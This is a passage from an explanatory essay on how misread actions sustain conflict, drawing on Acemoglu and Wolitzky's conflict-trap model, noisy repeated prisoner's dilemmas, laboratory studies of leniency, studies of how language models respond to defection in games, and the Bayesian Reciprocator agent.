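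By then B expects hostility from A whether A is normal or bad, since a normal A would be reacting to B's own hostility in round 2. B therefore learns nothing new from A's hostility and stays hostile in round 4, and the same thing happens in every later round. In this situation, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call a conflict trap, both sides keep acting on beliefs that a single peaceful act, correctly read, would have corrected.

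Two normal players fall into permanent conflict only if B misreads A's first act. If B read that act correctly, it would know from then on that A was normal. Even if A later misread B and became hostile, B would keep offering peace whenever it moved first, until A read one of B's acts correctly. The probability of permanent conflict is therefore 2 percent, the chance that B misreads the first act.

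Now suppose that *p* is 0.05. After a misreading in round 1, B's estimate that A is bad is 0.69, still above the new threshold of 0.65, so B is hostile in round 2. But errors are now common enough that A considers them a serious explanation for this hostility. The chance that at least one of two readings was wrong is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975, and A's estimate that B is bad is only about 0.53. This is below the threshold, so A acts peacefully in round 3. B reads this correctly 95 times in 100, in which case the two sides recover.

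At *p* = 0.05, one early error is therefore no longer enough to cause permanent conflict. B would have to misread A in both round 1 and round 3. A would then see B's hostility in round 4, raise its estimate to about 0.94, and give up. The chance of two such errors is 0.05², or 1 in 400. At *p* = 0.02, the chance of permanent conflict was 1 in 50, so reducing the error rate from 5 to 2 percent makes permanent conflict eight times as likely.

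A low error rate makes each error more convincing. Officials are less likely to look for an innocent explanation of a hostile report if they trust their radar than if they know it is often wrong. In this example, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's condition for the trap holds for error rates up to just under 3 percent. Lowering the error rate below that point still reduces the danger, because B is less likely to misread the first act.

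Both versions of the game begin with the same misread act, so that error alone is not enough to cause lasting conflict. In this version, A also suffers from a misunderstanding that prevents it from recognising B's hostility as a response. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army, who wrote that in such conflicts "everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence". They see a similar pattern over Taiwan. Most Americans thought that a visit to the island by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, was consistent with existing policy, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

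Knowing what the other side saw also matters when one side is actually tempted to take advantage. Thomas Schelling argued that a defender can discourage a rival from taking more and more by treating some line as a tripwire. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a model by Wolitzky in which this works if both sides can tell when the defender has seen the line crossed, the clearest signs of aggression are informative enough, and both sides care enough about the future. If only the defender can tell, it is tempted to ignore an apparent violation, because it expects the rival to behave and attributes the signal to bad luck. The rival can foresee this, so the tripwire does not deter it.

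### Why short memories produce cycles

Some conflicts stop and later resume. Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives fought wars in 1851 and 1854, and several more up to 1902. After about four decades of relative peace, they returned to large-scale violence in the 1940s, then signed a power-sharing agreement in 1957. Hard-line leaders such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez negotiated that agreement, so it did not depend on either side becoming more moderate.

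Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain such cycles with a model in which memory is limited. Each side is a series of generations. Each generation sees the other side's latest opening move and responds to it, then makes its own opening move in the next round. Each generation knows whether relations are hostile, but not how they became so.

When a generation sees hostility, it considers how many chances there have been for an error to start a conflict. The probability of at least one error in *n* readings is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so its estimate that the other side is bad is

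*m*/(*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)).

At *p* = 0.02, this estimate is 0.85 after one reading, 0.74 after two and 0.65 after three, which is below the threshold of 0.66. With three chances for an error, the conflict is too weak as evidence of the other side's type to justify hostility. The next generation to move first therefore acts peacefully whatever it has seen. If the other side reads this act correctly, peace returns until the next error. The count then restarts, giving the two sides a fresh start every three rounds.

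The following table shows the model's results for four error rates. A round is hostile if at least one of two normal sides acts with hostility.

| Error rate | Estimate that the other side is bad after one hostile reading | Rounds from one fresh start to the next | Share of rounds that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.69 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 2% | 0.85 | 3 | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0.92 | 6 | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 58 | 2.9% |

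Making errors fifty times rarer reduces hostility by only about three fifths. Conflicts start less often, but each lasts longer because it takes many more rounds before an error becomes a believable explanation for the conflict. As the error rate approaches zero, the share of hostile rounds approaches about 2.8 percent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the share never falls to zero unless mistrust falls too.

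An international organisation that mediates by helping countries observe each other more accurately will therefore prevent some conflicts and prolong others. Acemoglu and Wolitzky expect much better results if it also reduces mistrust, since conflict disappears when *m* and *p* both approach zero. The organisation might do better still by helping each side see how the other has interpreted its acts, which would bring them closer to the version of the game in which both know about errors and normal players always make peace in the end.

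### How many conflicts are tragic?

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) had already shown, using a model of an arms race, that an arms build-up can make a perfectly rational neighbour more afraid. Mistrust can therefore grow without any mistake in reasoning, whereas Jervis attributed much of the spiral to psychological bias.

Kydd nevertheless concluded that tragic spirals, in which both sides want only security, should be a small share of the conflicts we observe, especially as information improves. This conclusion rests on a model from the 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Each side receives an imperfect report about whether the other is aggressive, and then they play once. Two players who want only security clash because of a misleading report. As reports improve, these clashes become rarer, but aggressive players still cause conflict.

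Acemoglu and Wolitzky object that this fails when the game is repeated and memories are short, because tragic conflicts then last longer as errors become rarer. They consider their result closer to the view of Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, who expected conflict even between states that prefer peace.

The gap between the two conclusions depends on the payoffs. If each side has a 10 percent chance of being bad, 81 percent of pairs consist of two normal players. The other 19 percent include at least one bad player and are hostile in every round. With short memories, normal pairs are hostile in about 2.8 percent of rounds as errors become very rare, so they account for about 11 percent of all hostile rounds. That share is small, as Kydd expected, but better information doesn't reduce it to zero.

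If *l* is 5 instead of 0.5, the loss from being caught off guard is ten times as large. The sequential threshold falls to about 0.17, so a generation needs far more reason to suspect an error before it will risk a peaceful act. Normal pairs are then hostile in about 31 percent of rounds, and this tragic conflict makes up 57 percent of all hostile rounds instead of a small share.

If both sides remember everything, permanent conflict between normal players requires at least one error at the start. As the error rate approaches zero, so do the probability of such conflict and its share of all conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's objection to Kydd therefore depends on short memory, because repetition and private errors alone are not enough to support it.

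### Can normal players reassure each other?

Players in these models reveal their types only through moves they would have made anyway. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked whether a state can take a risk to show that it is trustworthy.

Suppose A and B play the simultaneous game twice, and both rounds matter equally. If normal players are peaceful in the first round and bad players are not, each player learns the other's type from that round. A normal player that starts peacefully earns (1 − *m*) − *ml* in the first round and another 1 − *m* in the second, when it can match its action to the other's type. If it starts with hostility, it earns (1 − *m*)*g* and then nothing, because the other side now thinks it is bad. Starting peacefully is better when *m* is at most (2 − *g*)/(2 − *g* + *l*). With *g* = *l* = 0.5, this threshold is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a single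 round, so a normal player will take a larger risk when it has a second round in which to use what it learned.

This calculation assumes that a bad player never pretends to be peaceful. A real aggressor might behave well in the first round to exploit the other side in the second. A gesture that an aggressor would make just as willingly is not evidence of peaceful intent. But Kydd finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

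In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model of the security dilemma in laboratory experiments. They found strong support for the model's predictions about the direction of signals' effects. This is evidence that people respond to the incentives Kydd describes, though laboratory subjects don't risk invasion when they trust the wrong partner.

States may find reassurance harder than Kydd's model implies. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a rising power has good reason to behave well while others can still constrain it, so its good behaviour now is weak evidence of what it will do when it is stronger. Many reassuring gestures, such as disarming, also make an honest state more vulnerable. Honest states may therefore hold back, which makes it easier for dishonest ones to pass as honest. A gesture can also be ambiguous,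 since a state may concede on issues that matter little to its neighbour and keep its ambitions on those that matter most. Yoder does not rule out reassurance, but expects it to be harder than convincing an opponent that one is willing to fight.

A state can also look for gestures that are hard to misread. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example is Nelson Mandela at the 1995 Rugby World Cup. Many white South Africans feared what majority rule would bring. Mandela wore the jersey of the national team, which people still associated with apartheid, and presented the trophy to its Afrikaner captain. In the model, a leader who makes such a gesture lowers *p* for one important act. A leader who cares about later rounds can also act peacefully during a conflict when a more short-sighted leader would not.

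### What the trap depends on

The assumption that players ignore the future is the one most likely to exaggerate the trap. Acemoglu and Wolitzky adopt it so that nobody makes a peaceful move just to see what happens. In the example with *p* = 0.02, a peaceful act by A in round 3 would lower its payoff in that round by about 0.11 on average. But there is about a 13 percent chance that B is a normal player that misread A's first act, and convincing such a player that A is peaceful would raise A's payoff by roughly 1 in every later round. If B otherwise behaved as in the model, A would gain from the peaceful act as long as it cared about the next few rounds almost as much as the present one. Governments that plan years ahead should therefore escape some of the traps that catch the model's players, unless one more peaceful move could lead to a catastrophe.

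The assumption that bad players are never peaceful makes recovery too easy, because a single act correctly read as peaceful proves that a player is normal. If aggressors sometimes behaved well, or if B sometimes mistook hostile acts for peaceful ones, building the same trust would take many peaceful acts. Permanent war can still occur with errors in both directions, as it does in a model by Dominic Rohner, Mathias Thoenig and Fabrizio Zilibotti in which only one side is unsure of the other's type.

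Real states also don't fall into just two types. A government may want only one disputed island, and its successor may want more or less. If types can change, old evidence gradually loses its value, so a trap need not be permanent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that beliefs may then never settle and can stay far from the truth for long periods.

Finally, both players know the error rate and apply Bayes' rule without mistakes. Simulated agents with observation errors may come closer to this than governments do. The trap can be worse when players fall short of it. Suppose that *p* is 0.05 but A assumes that B always reads A's peaceful acts correctly. When B sends warships in round 2, A does not consider that B may have misread it in round 1. The only innocent explanation left is that A has misread B, so A's estimate of the probability that B is bad becomes 0.69 instead of 0.53. That is high enough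 to make A hostile in round 3. One error by B is now enough to cause permanent conflict, and the probability of such conflict rises from 1 in 400 to 1 in 20.

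## Accidental defections in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma concerns players that follow a fixed rule, choosing each move based only on the last move or two. Unlike the players in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, they don't infer anything about the other side from a hostile act, so they respond to an accidental defection exactly as they would to a deliberate one. Whether they return to cooperation depends on how their rules respond to defection.

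The examples below use the standard payoffs. Each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. "Noise" is the small chance that an accident reverses a player's move in any round.

### How one accident undoes tit-for-tat

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. This rule won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments for the game (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007, *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*). Suppose players A and B both use it, and A defects by accident in round 2.

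| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap roles each round after that, so each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. Only another accident can end the pattern. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperation. If the other player defects by mistake, both defect and get 1 per round until the next accident.

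In the long run each player averages 2.25, however rare accidents are. A's move in round 100 copies B's move in round 99, which copies A's in round 98, and so on back to a first move that was meant to be cooperative. A therefore cooperates in round 100 if the number of accidents along this chain is even, and defects if it is odd. In a long enough game, even and odd become equally likely. B's move in the same round comes from a separate chain with its own accidents. So the four outcomes each occur in a quarter of rounds, and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins.

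Making accidents rarer only delays the decline. At 1 percent noise, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in round *t* with probability (1 + 0.98ᵗ)/2. This probability falls to 68 percent in round 50, when the average payoff is 2.58, and to 57 percent in round 100, when the average payoff is 2.38.

### Rules that recover from accidents

**Generous tit-for-tat.** A generous player always cooperates after a cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability *q*. More forgiveness ends feuds sooner, but too much makes cheating profitable. Suppose B is generous and A defects once on purpose, then goes back to cooperating. A gains 5 − 3 = 2 in the round when it cheats. In the next round B retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and A then gets 0 instead of 3. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

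3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, or *q* ≤ 1/3.

A must also have no reason to defect permanently. Always defecting would earn it 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* per round, which is no more than 3 if *q* is at most 1/2. The first limit is stricter, so B can safely forgive at most one defection in three. This assumes that A cares about the next round as much as the present one. If there is only a 7/8 chance of another round, the limit falls to about 0.24.

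Now let two such players meet at 1 percent noise, and let *c* be the share of rounds in which each cooperates in the long run. If one player cooperates, the other cooperates next with probability 0.99. If one defects, the other cooperates next with probability 1/3 × 0.99 + 2/3 × 0.01, or about 0.337. So

*c* = 0.99*c* + 0.337(1 − *c*),

which gives *c* ≈ 0.97. On average, an accident leads to only two more defections before someone forgives, and each player earns about 2.97 per round.

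**Contrition.** A contrite player keeps track of who is in the wrong, meaning who has defected without provocation and not yet cooperated again. It defects only if the other player is in the wrong and it is not in the wrong itself. After A's accident in round 2, B retaliates in round 3, but A cooperates because it is in the wrong. A is then no longer in the wrong, so both cooperate in round 4. Each gets 5 over rounds 2 and 3 instead of 6.

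Contrition depends on both players having seen the same act. Suppose instead that A cooperates in round 2 but B misreads this as a defection. B retaliates in round 3. A doesn't know what B saw, so it takes the retaliation for an unprovoked defection and retaliates in round 4. By then B considers the matter settled and takes A's move for a new offence. They then take turns defecting, like two tit-for-tat players. The same misunderstanding keeps Acemoglu and Wolitzky's players in conflict. Generous players can recover from a misread action as well as from an accident, because forgiving doesn't require knowing how the conflict began.

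A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, found that the rule was unexpectedly successful in evolutionary simulations. After A's accidental defection in round 2, A has earned 5 and defects again, while B has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both get 1 in round 3, so both switch back to cooperation in round 4. Over rounds 2 and 3, A gets 6, as it would have without the accident, and B gets 1 instead of 6.

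These rules differ most when the other player really is a defector. For an opponent who always defects, the table leaves out noise and the opening round.

| Rule | Average for two players using it, at 1% noise | Average against a permanent defector | What the defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (*q* = 1/3) | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 1 | 1 |
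| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.5 | 3 |

A generous player loses a third of a point per round against a defector because it cooperates every third round. A contrite player loses nothing, because it owes no amends to an opponent who is always in the wrong. A win-stay, lose-shift player is the easiest to exploit. It earns only 1 from mutual defection and 0 from cooperating with a defector, so it switches after every round. The defector then earns 3 on average, as much as it would from mutual cooperation. At 1 percent noise, the defector earns about 2.99, slightly more than the 2.95 that win-stay, lose-shift players each earn against one another. Defectors can therefore invade a group using this rule at these payoffs, but not if the payoff for mutual cooperation is somewhat higher.

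These players use forgiveness as a substitute for working out what the other player wants. A generous player forgives a third of all defections, regardless of how many are accidental. A contrite player only keeps track of who defected first. A player that could tell accidental defections from deliberate ones would forgive only the accidental ones. The Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that uses its partner's actions to estimate what the partner wants, is an attempt to get closer to this.

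### How people play under noise

To test how people deal with accidents, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a Harvard laboratory, with a new partner for each game. After every round there was a 7/8 chance of another. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Two further treatments used error rates of 1/16 and zero. Players knew the error rate, and the computer told them when it had reversed their own move. They saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one.

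Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment. When the partner gained only 3 points, permanent defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32 percent of rounds. In the other three treatments, which had the same error rate, they cooperated in 49 to 61 percent of rounds.

Fudenberg and colleagues measured leniency, which means continuing to cooperate after a partner's first defection, and forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after punishing the partner. The figures below are for the highest benefit of cooperation.

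| Error rate | Rounds with cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were much more patient with defections that might have been accidents. Many explained afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. They were somewhat more patient at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8, even though a defection is more likely to be an accident at the higher rate. Fudenberg and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

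To infer which rules people followed, they took the last four games of each session, by which time players had some experience. They listed 20 candidate rules and assumed that each person had used one of them throughout, with occasional slips. They then calculated which mixture of rules made the observed choices most likely. At the highest benefit and an error rate of 1/8, the estimates were:

- 23 percent always defected.
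- 20 percent played tit-for-two-tats, which means defecting only after the partner has defected twice in a row.
- 12 percent also waited for two defections in a row, but then punished for two rounds.
- 11 percent waited for three rounds in a row with a defection by either player, and then defected permanently.
- 9 percent retaliated only after three defections in a row.
- 7 percent played tit-for-tat.

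The remaining players used various other rules. No one appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift in any of the treatments with the 1/8 error rate, even though the experimenters had chosen the highest benefit so that it would be an equilibrium. They had suspected that people would find it strange to cooperate right after mutual defection. Given how the others played, win-stay, lose-shift would also have earned only about 25 points per game, compared with 30 for tit-for-two-tats and 29 for tit-for-tat.

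The method can't identify every rule. Games lasted only about eight rounds, and the method may miss rules that fewer than 5 percent of players use. It also classifies generous tit-for-tat as retaliation after three defections, unless the candidate rules include some that involve chance. When Fudenberg and colleagues added such rules, they still found that most leniency came from players who looked back more than one round rather than forgiving at random. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, a successful one by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

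Waiting for a second defection is a crude way to tell accidents from hostility. At an error rate of 1/8, a player who means to cooperate will defect twice in a row in only about one of every 64 pairs of rounds, so a second defection is much stronger evidence of hostility than the first. But a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating can exploit this patience, because they never defect twice in a row. With the standard payoffs, the alternator averages 4 per round against a tit-for-two-tats player, who averages 1.5. Almost nobody in the experiment tried this. At the highest benefit, defecting once at the start and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned only 0.2 percent more than the best rule people used.

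The permanent defectors lost more by their mistake. At the highest benefit, they could expect only 21 points per game, about 30 percent less than the tit-for-two-tats players. About 16 percent of players in that treatment defected in more than 85 percent of all rounds. Defecting is the best reply if everyone else defects regardless, and a player who believes they do and never tries cooperating has little chance to learn otherwise. Noise makes learning harder still, because a partner's cooperation might also be an accident. Like Stein's stag-hunt player who mistrusts another for no reason, the permanent defectors acted on a mistaken suspicion.

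### What changes when people can see intentions

If leniency makes up for not knowing what the partner intended, people should need less of it when they do know. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested this with the same game and the same error rate of 1/8, but showed players both what their partner had done and what they had meant to do.

| Benefit from cooperation | Cooperation with intentions hidden | With intentions visible | Without errors |
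|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 points | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When players could see each other's intentions, cooperation returned to about the level of a game without accidents. Players mostly used simpler rules based only on the previous round, such as copying what the partner had *intended* to do. Leniency did not cause the increase in cooperation. When the partner's intention and act differed, players matched the intention 82 percent of the time. Rand and colleagues concluded that many players in the earlier experiment had looked further back because they were trying to infer intentions.

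Some players still gave weight to what their partner actually did. At the low benefit, about 15 percent punished accidental defections, even though they could see that their partner had meant to cooperate. At the high benefit, about 19 percent forgave a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident. So knowing a partner's intention does not by itself determine how to respond. For example, a player may worry that a partner who just defected by accident expects retaliation and will defect again.

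Outside a laboratory, people can rarely see each other's intentions, but they can state their own. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, let players announce which move they intended, without checking whether they told the truth. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and reduced it when they were low. An announcement is therefore no substitute for seeing the intention itself, because a player can claim that a deliberate defection was an accident.

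People also respond to what kind of partner they think they have. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds against each of three opponents, presented as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. According to the study's table of opponents, all three were the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, but the description still affected most measures of how people cooperated. A tit-for-tat player would have responded to the same moves in the same way whatever the label. The study was small and did not include accidental defections, but it suggests that people start with a view of their opponent and don't form it from the moves alone.

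### Language models after a defection

Early language models could be very unforgiving. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), a GPT model told to care about fairness played games of five rounds. If it cooperated and its opponent defected, it cooperated in the next round only about 2 percent of the time. Two models told to care about fairness almost always cooperated, but when one was told to be selfish instead, cooperation fell below 20 percent.

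*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested how GPT-4, a model from 2023, reacted to a single defection. The game had a known length of ten rounds, and GPT-4 played against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every later round. Changing the order of the options, their names or the units of payment made little difference in most cases.

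GPT-4's refusal to forgive a single defection does not seem to come from mistaking it for lasting hostility. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player, a simple program, would defect once and cooperate otherwise, GPT-4 still defected in every round, including the first. This suggests it was not defecting because it expected more betrayals. In their game, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points and mutual cooperation earned 8, so by not forgiving, GPT-4 collected 90 points in the last nine rounds instead of 72. The same behaviour could have lowered its score against an opponent that responded to its moves.

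When Akata and colleagues instead told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started to cooperate again. They took the idea from Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment with people, where the effect was in the same direction. But the result doesn't show that GPT-4 reasoned about the other player's intentions. The remark about mistakes may also have suggested that forgiveness was expected, and GPT-4 might have just followed that hint.

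A model can also write a whole strategy before the game instead of choosing one move at a time. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, for strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. They turned these into programs that played matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. In some matches, each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed.

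Without noise, the cooperative and neutral strategies mostly resembled tit-for-tat and worked very well. When cooperative strategies from the same model played each other, they earned about 3 points per round with the plainest prompt. With noise, GPT-4o's strategies earned 2.62 and Claude's earned 2.07. Two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 at this noise level, and two generous players who forgive a third of defections average 2.74. GPT-4o's strategies recovered from some accidents, while Claude's did worse than plain tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues observed that Claude's strategies often compared their own total score with the opponent's. This might explain the result, since an accident that put the opponent ahead would look like exploitation.

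Claude did much better when the prompt described a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, before introducing the game. Its cooperative strategies then earned 2.51 with noise. Willis and colleagues suggest that the model recognised possible accidents more easily in a real-world setting. However, its aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies also became hard to tell apart, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had difficulty with intentions.

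Willis and colleagues also simulated populations in which players copied more successful ones until a single attitude remained. Starting from equal numbers, Claude's aggressive strategies took over in 4 percent of runs without noise and 15 percent with it. When the model had first criticised and revised its strategies, the figures were 16 and 37 percent. Willis and colleagues think that noise hides aggression, because the victim can no longer be sure that a defection was deliberate. A simpler explanation may be that noise also narrowed the gaps between the strategies' scores, which gave luck more influence on which attitude survived. Luck alone would let the aggressive strategies win a third of the time.

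At least one newer model responds differently from GPT-4. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested Google's Gemini Pro in a Cournot game, in which two firms choose how much to produce and a larger total lowers the price for both. The firms do best jointly by producing 3.75 units each, but firms that each pursue only their own profit produce 5. Once the firms were cooperating, the researchers forced the opponent to produce 5.625 units in round 6, the most profitable way to cheat. Gemini raised its output to 5. In round 7 they had the opponent produce only 2.5 units, less than its fair share, and Gemini went back to 3.75.

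Gemini punished a betrayal but accepted the opponent's concession at once, although it could have exploited it by producing more. The concession resembles contrition because the opponent gave up profit to make amends. A single defection followed by ordinary cooperation, as in GPT-4's test, is a weaker signal. It is also hard to say how much of this behaviour came from the model rather than the prompt. In a related game, Yao and colleagues instructed the agent in its prompt to match cooperative moves and punish exploitation, which is nearly tit-for-tat.

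Models also differ greatly in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on a range of games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. In one example, the opponent had cooperated four times and then defected twice. GPT-5 Nano defected, citing the opponent's defections. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated, explaining that this would benefit both players in the long run. Gemini 3 Pro also cooperated, to protect its reputation, but it defected in the last round, when a reputation was no longer useful. None of the three mentioned that the opponent's defections might have been mistakes, though the rules gave them no reason to think so.

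A high rate of cooperation doesn't show that a model can recognise an accidental defection. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people with several smaller models. People cooperated 56 percent of the time with a fixed partner but only 29 percent when their partners kept changing, which gave them less chance to reward or punish anyone. Most of the models cooperated about as much in both conditions, or more with changing partners, and Qwen cooperated in every round. A player that always cooperates will never retaliate for an accident, but a deliberate defector can exploit it indefinitely. Fudenberg and colleagues could tell that people took accidents into account because people were more lenient when errors were possible. Tests of newer models seldom vary the error rate in this way, so it is unclear whether these models' leniency depends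 on how likely a defection is to be a mistake.

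## Agents that infer others' goals by Bayes' rule

Generous tit-for-tat forgives a fixed share of defections. An agent with an explicit opponent model can instead estimate how likely a defection would be from a friendly partner and from a selfish one, and forgive accordingly. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) presents such an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It copes well with accidents, but it assumes that the other agent saw the same events and that its list of possible types includes the other agent's true type. If either assumption is wrong, correct Bayesian updating can make the agent more confident in a false belief.

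### What the Reciprocator wants

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate the agent with a simple game. One player, the donor, can pay 1 to give the other player 3, or keep its money. The players then swap roles. A selfish player counts only its own payoff, so it always keeps. An altruist counts the other's payoff as much as its own, so it always gives. A Reciprocator's utility is

own payoff + *b* × the other's payoff,

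where *b* is the probability it assigns to the other being a Reciprocator too. It therefore gives when 3*b* is greater than 1, or when *b* is above one third. It cares only about its own kind, and would refuse to help a known altruist just as it would refuse a known egoist.

Nobody can see another player's type, so the Reciprocator estimates it from behaviour. After each act, it multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that this type would have acted that way, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose players do the opposite of what they intended 5 percent of the time, and B starts by giving A a 0.5 probability of being a Reciprocator, 0.25 of being selfish and 0.25 of being an altruist. A moves first and refuses to give. If A is an altruist, or a Reciprocator with the same starting beliefs about B, it meant to give.

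| A's possible type | Probability before | Chance that this type refuses | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 0.09 |
| Selfish | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 | 0.86 |
| Altruist | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |

One refusal has raised the probability that A is selfish from 0.25 to 0.86. The probability that A is a Reciprocator is now well below one third, so B stops giving.

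The same refusal has much less effect on an established relationship. If B assigns a probability of 0.98 to A being a Reciprocator and 0.01 to each other type, one refusal raises "selfish" to only 0.16 and lowers "Reciprocator" to 0.83, and B keeps giving. A second refusal in a row would raise "selfish" to 0.78, and B would stop. B thus treats a stranger much as tit-for-tat would and an old partner much as tit-for-two-tats would, although nobody programmed either rule. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to the weight people give to first impressions.

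Gifts alone can't build that much trust. An altruist gives as readily as a Reciprocator, so however many gifts B sees, it still considers A only twice as likely to be a Reciprocator as an altruist, and its trust can't rise above two thirds. B must also see A refuse someone who looks selfish, which an altruist would do only by accident. In the simulations, Reciprocators often recognised selfish partners after a few interactions but took longer to tell Reciprocators from altruists. They learned the difference faster when they could watch their partners deal with other players.

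### Why it must also model the other's beliefs

Suppose that A and B are both Reciprocators and that A's opening refusal was an accident. B refuses in turn. A knows that B has just seen a refusal, so it should expect even a Reciprocator to refuse. B's refusal therefore makes it much less likely that B is an altruist, but does not help A tell whether B is a Reciprocator or selfish. A's probabilities become 0.66 for Reciprocator and 0.33 for selfish, so A gives on its next turn. This gift exactly cancels the effect of the earlier refusal on B's beliefs, which return to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and B gives again. The result is much like contrition, but A reaches it by working out what B must have thought. If A had instead assumed that a friendly B would give regardless, it would have concluded that B was selfish with probability 0.86 and retaliated.

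In principle, this reasoning never ends, because A must consider what B thinks A thinks, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the regress by giving each pair of players one common set of beliefs, the beliefs an outsider would form from the events both players saw. This works as long as the two players saw the same events.

A misread action breaks this condition. In the right-hand column below, A gives, but B sees a refusal. The other assumptions are the same as before.

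| | Accident: A means to give but keeps | Misread action: A gives but B sees it keep |
|---|---|---|
| B's probability that A is selfish | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| B's response | Refuses | Refuses |
| A's probability that B is selfish | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| A's next move | Gives | Refuses |
| B's probability that A is selfish | 0.25 | 0.99 |

Contrite players fail because of the same misunderstanding. A thinks B's refusal was unprovoked, and B thinks A's reply is a second offence. Both then reason correctly from different histories, and each new move confirms what they already believe. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's players know that the other side may have misread them, whereas the Reciprocator allows only for accidents, not for misreadings.

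### How Reciprocators fare in simulated evolution

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in simulated populations of ten players. A program generated each decision at random, varying the number of people affected, the options, the costs and the benefits. No two decisions were alike, so players couldn't rely on a rule written for one game. From time to time a player adopted another's type, usually that of a more successful player, and occasionally switched to a type at random.

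When accidents affected 2.5 percent of actions, selfish players did best if each pair interacted only once or twice, but Reciprocators became the most common type if pairs interacted three or more times. When each pair interacted nine times, Reciprocators outcompeted selfish players as long as the accident rate was below about 30 percent. Frequent accidents make each act weaker evidence, so players need more interactions to identify one another.

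The researchers also tested Reciprocators in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma against fixed rules, including tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. Cooperation among the fixed rules broke down once accidents affected more than a tenth of moves, while Reciprocators kept cooperating at two to three times that rate.

These results probably overstate how well the Reciprocator does, because the selfish players in the random games choose whatever benefits them most in the current decision and so never give in order to win trust. A selfish agent that planned ahead could behave like a Reciprocator until the last few rounds and then stop. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that other players would recognize an impostor after it defected a few times, but a short game may end before then.

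### Reputation when observers see different things

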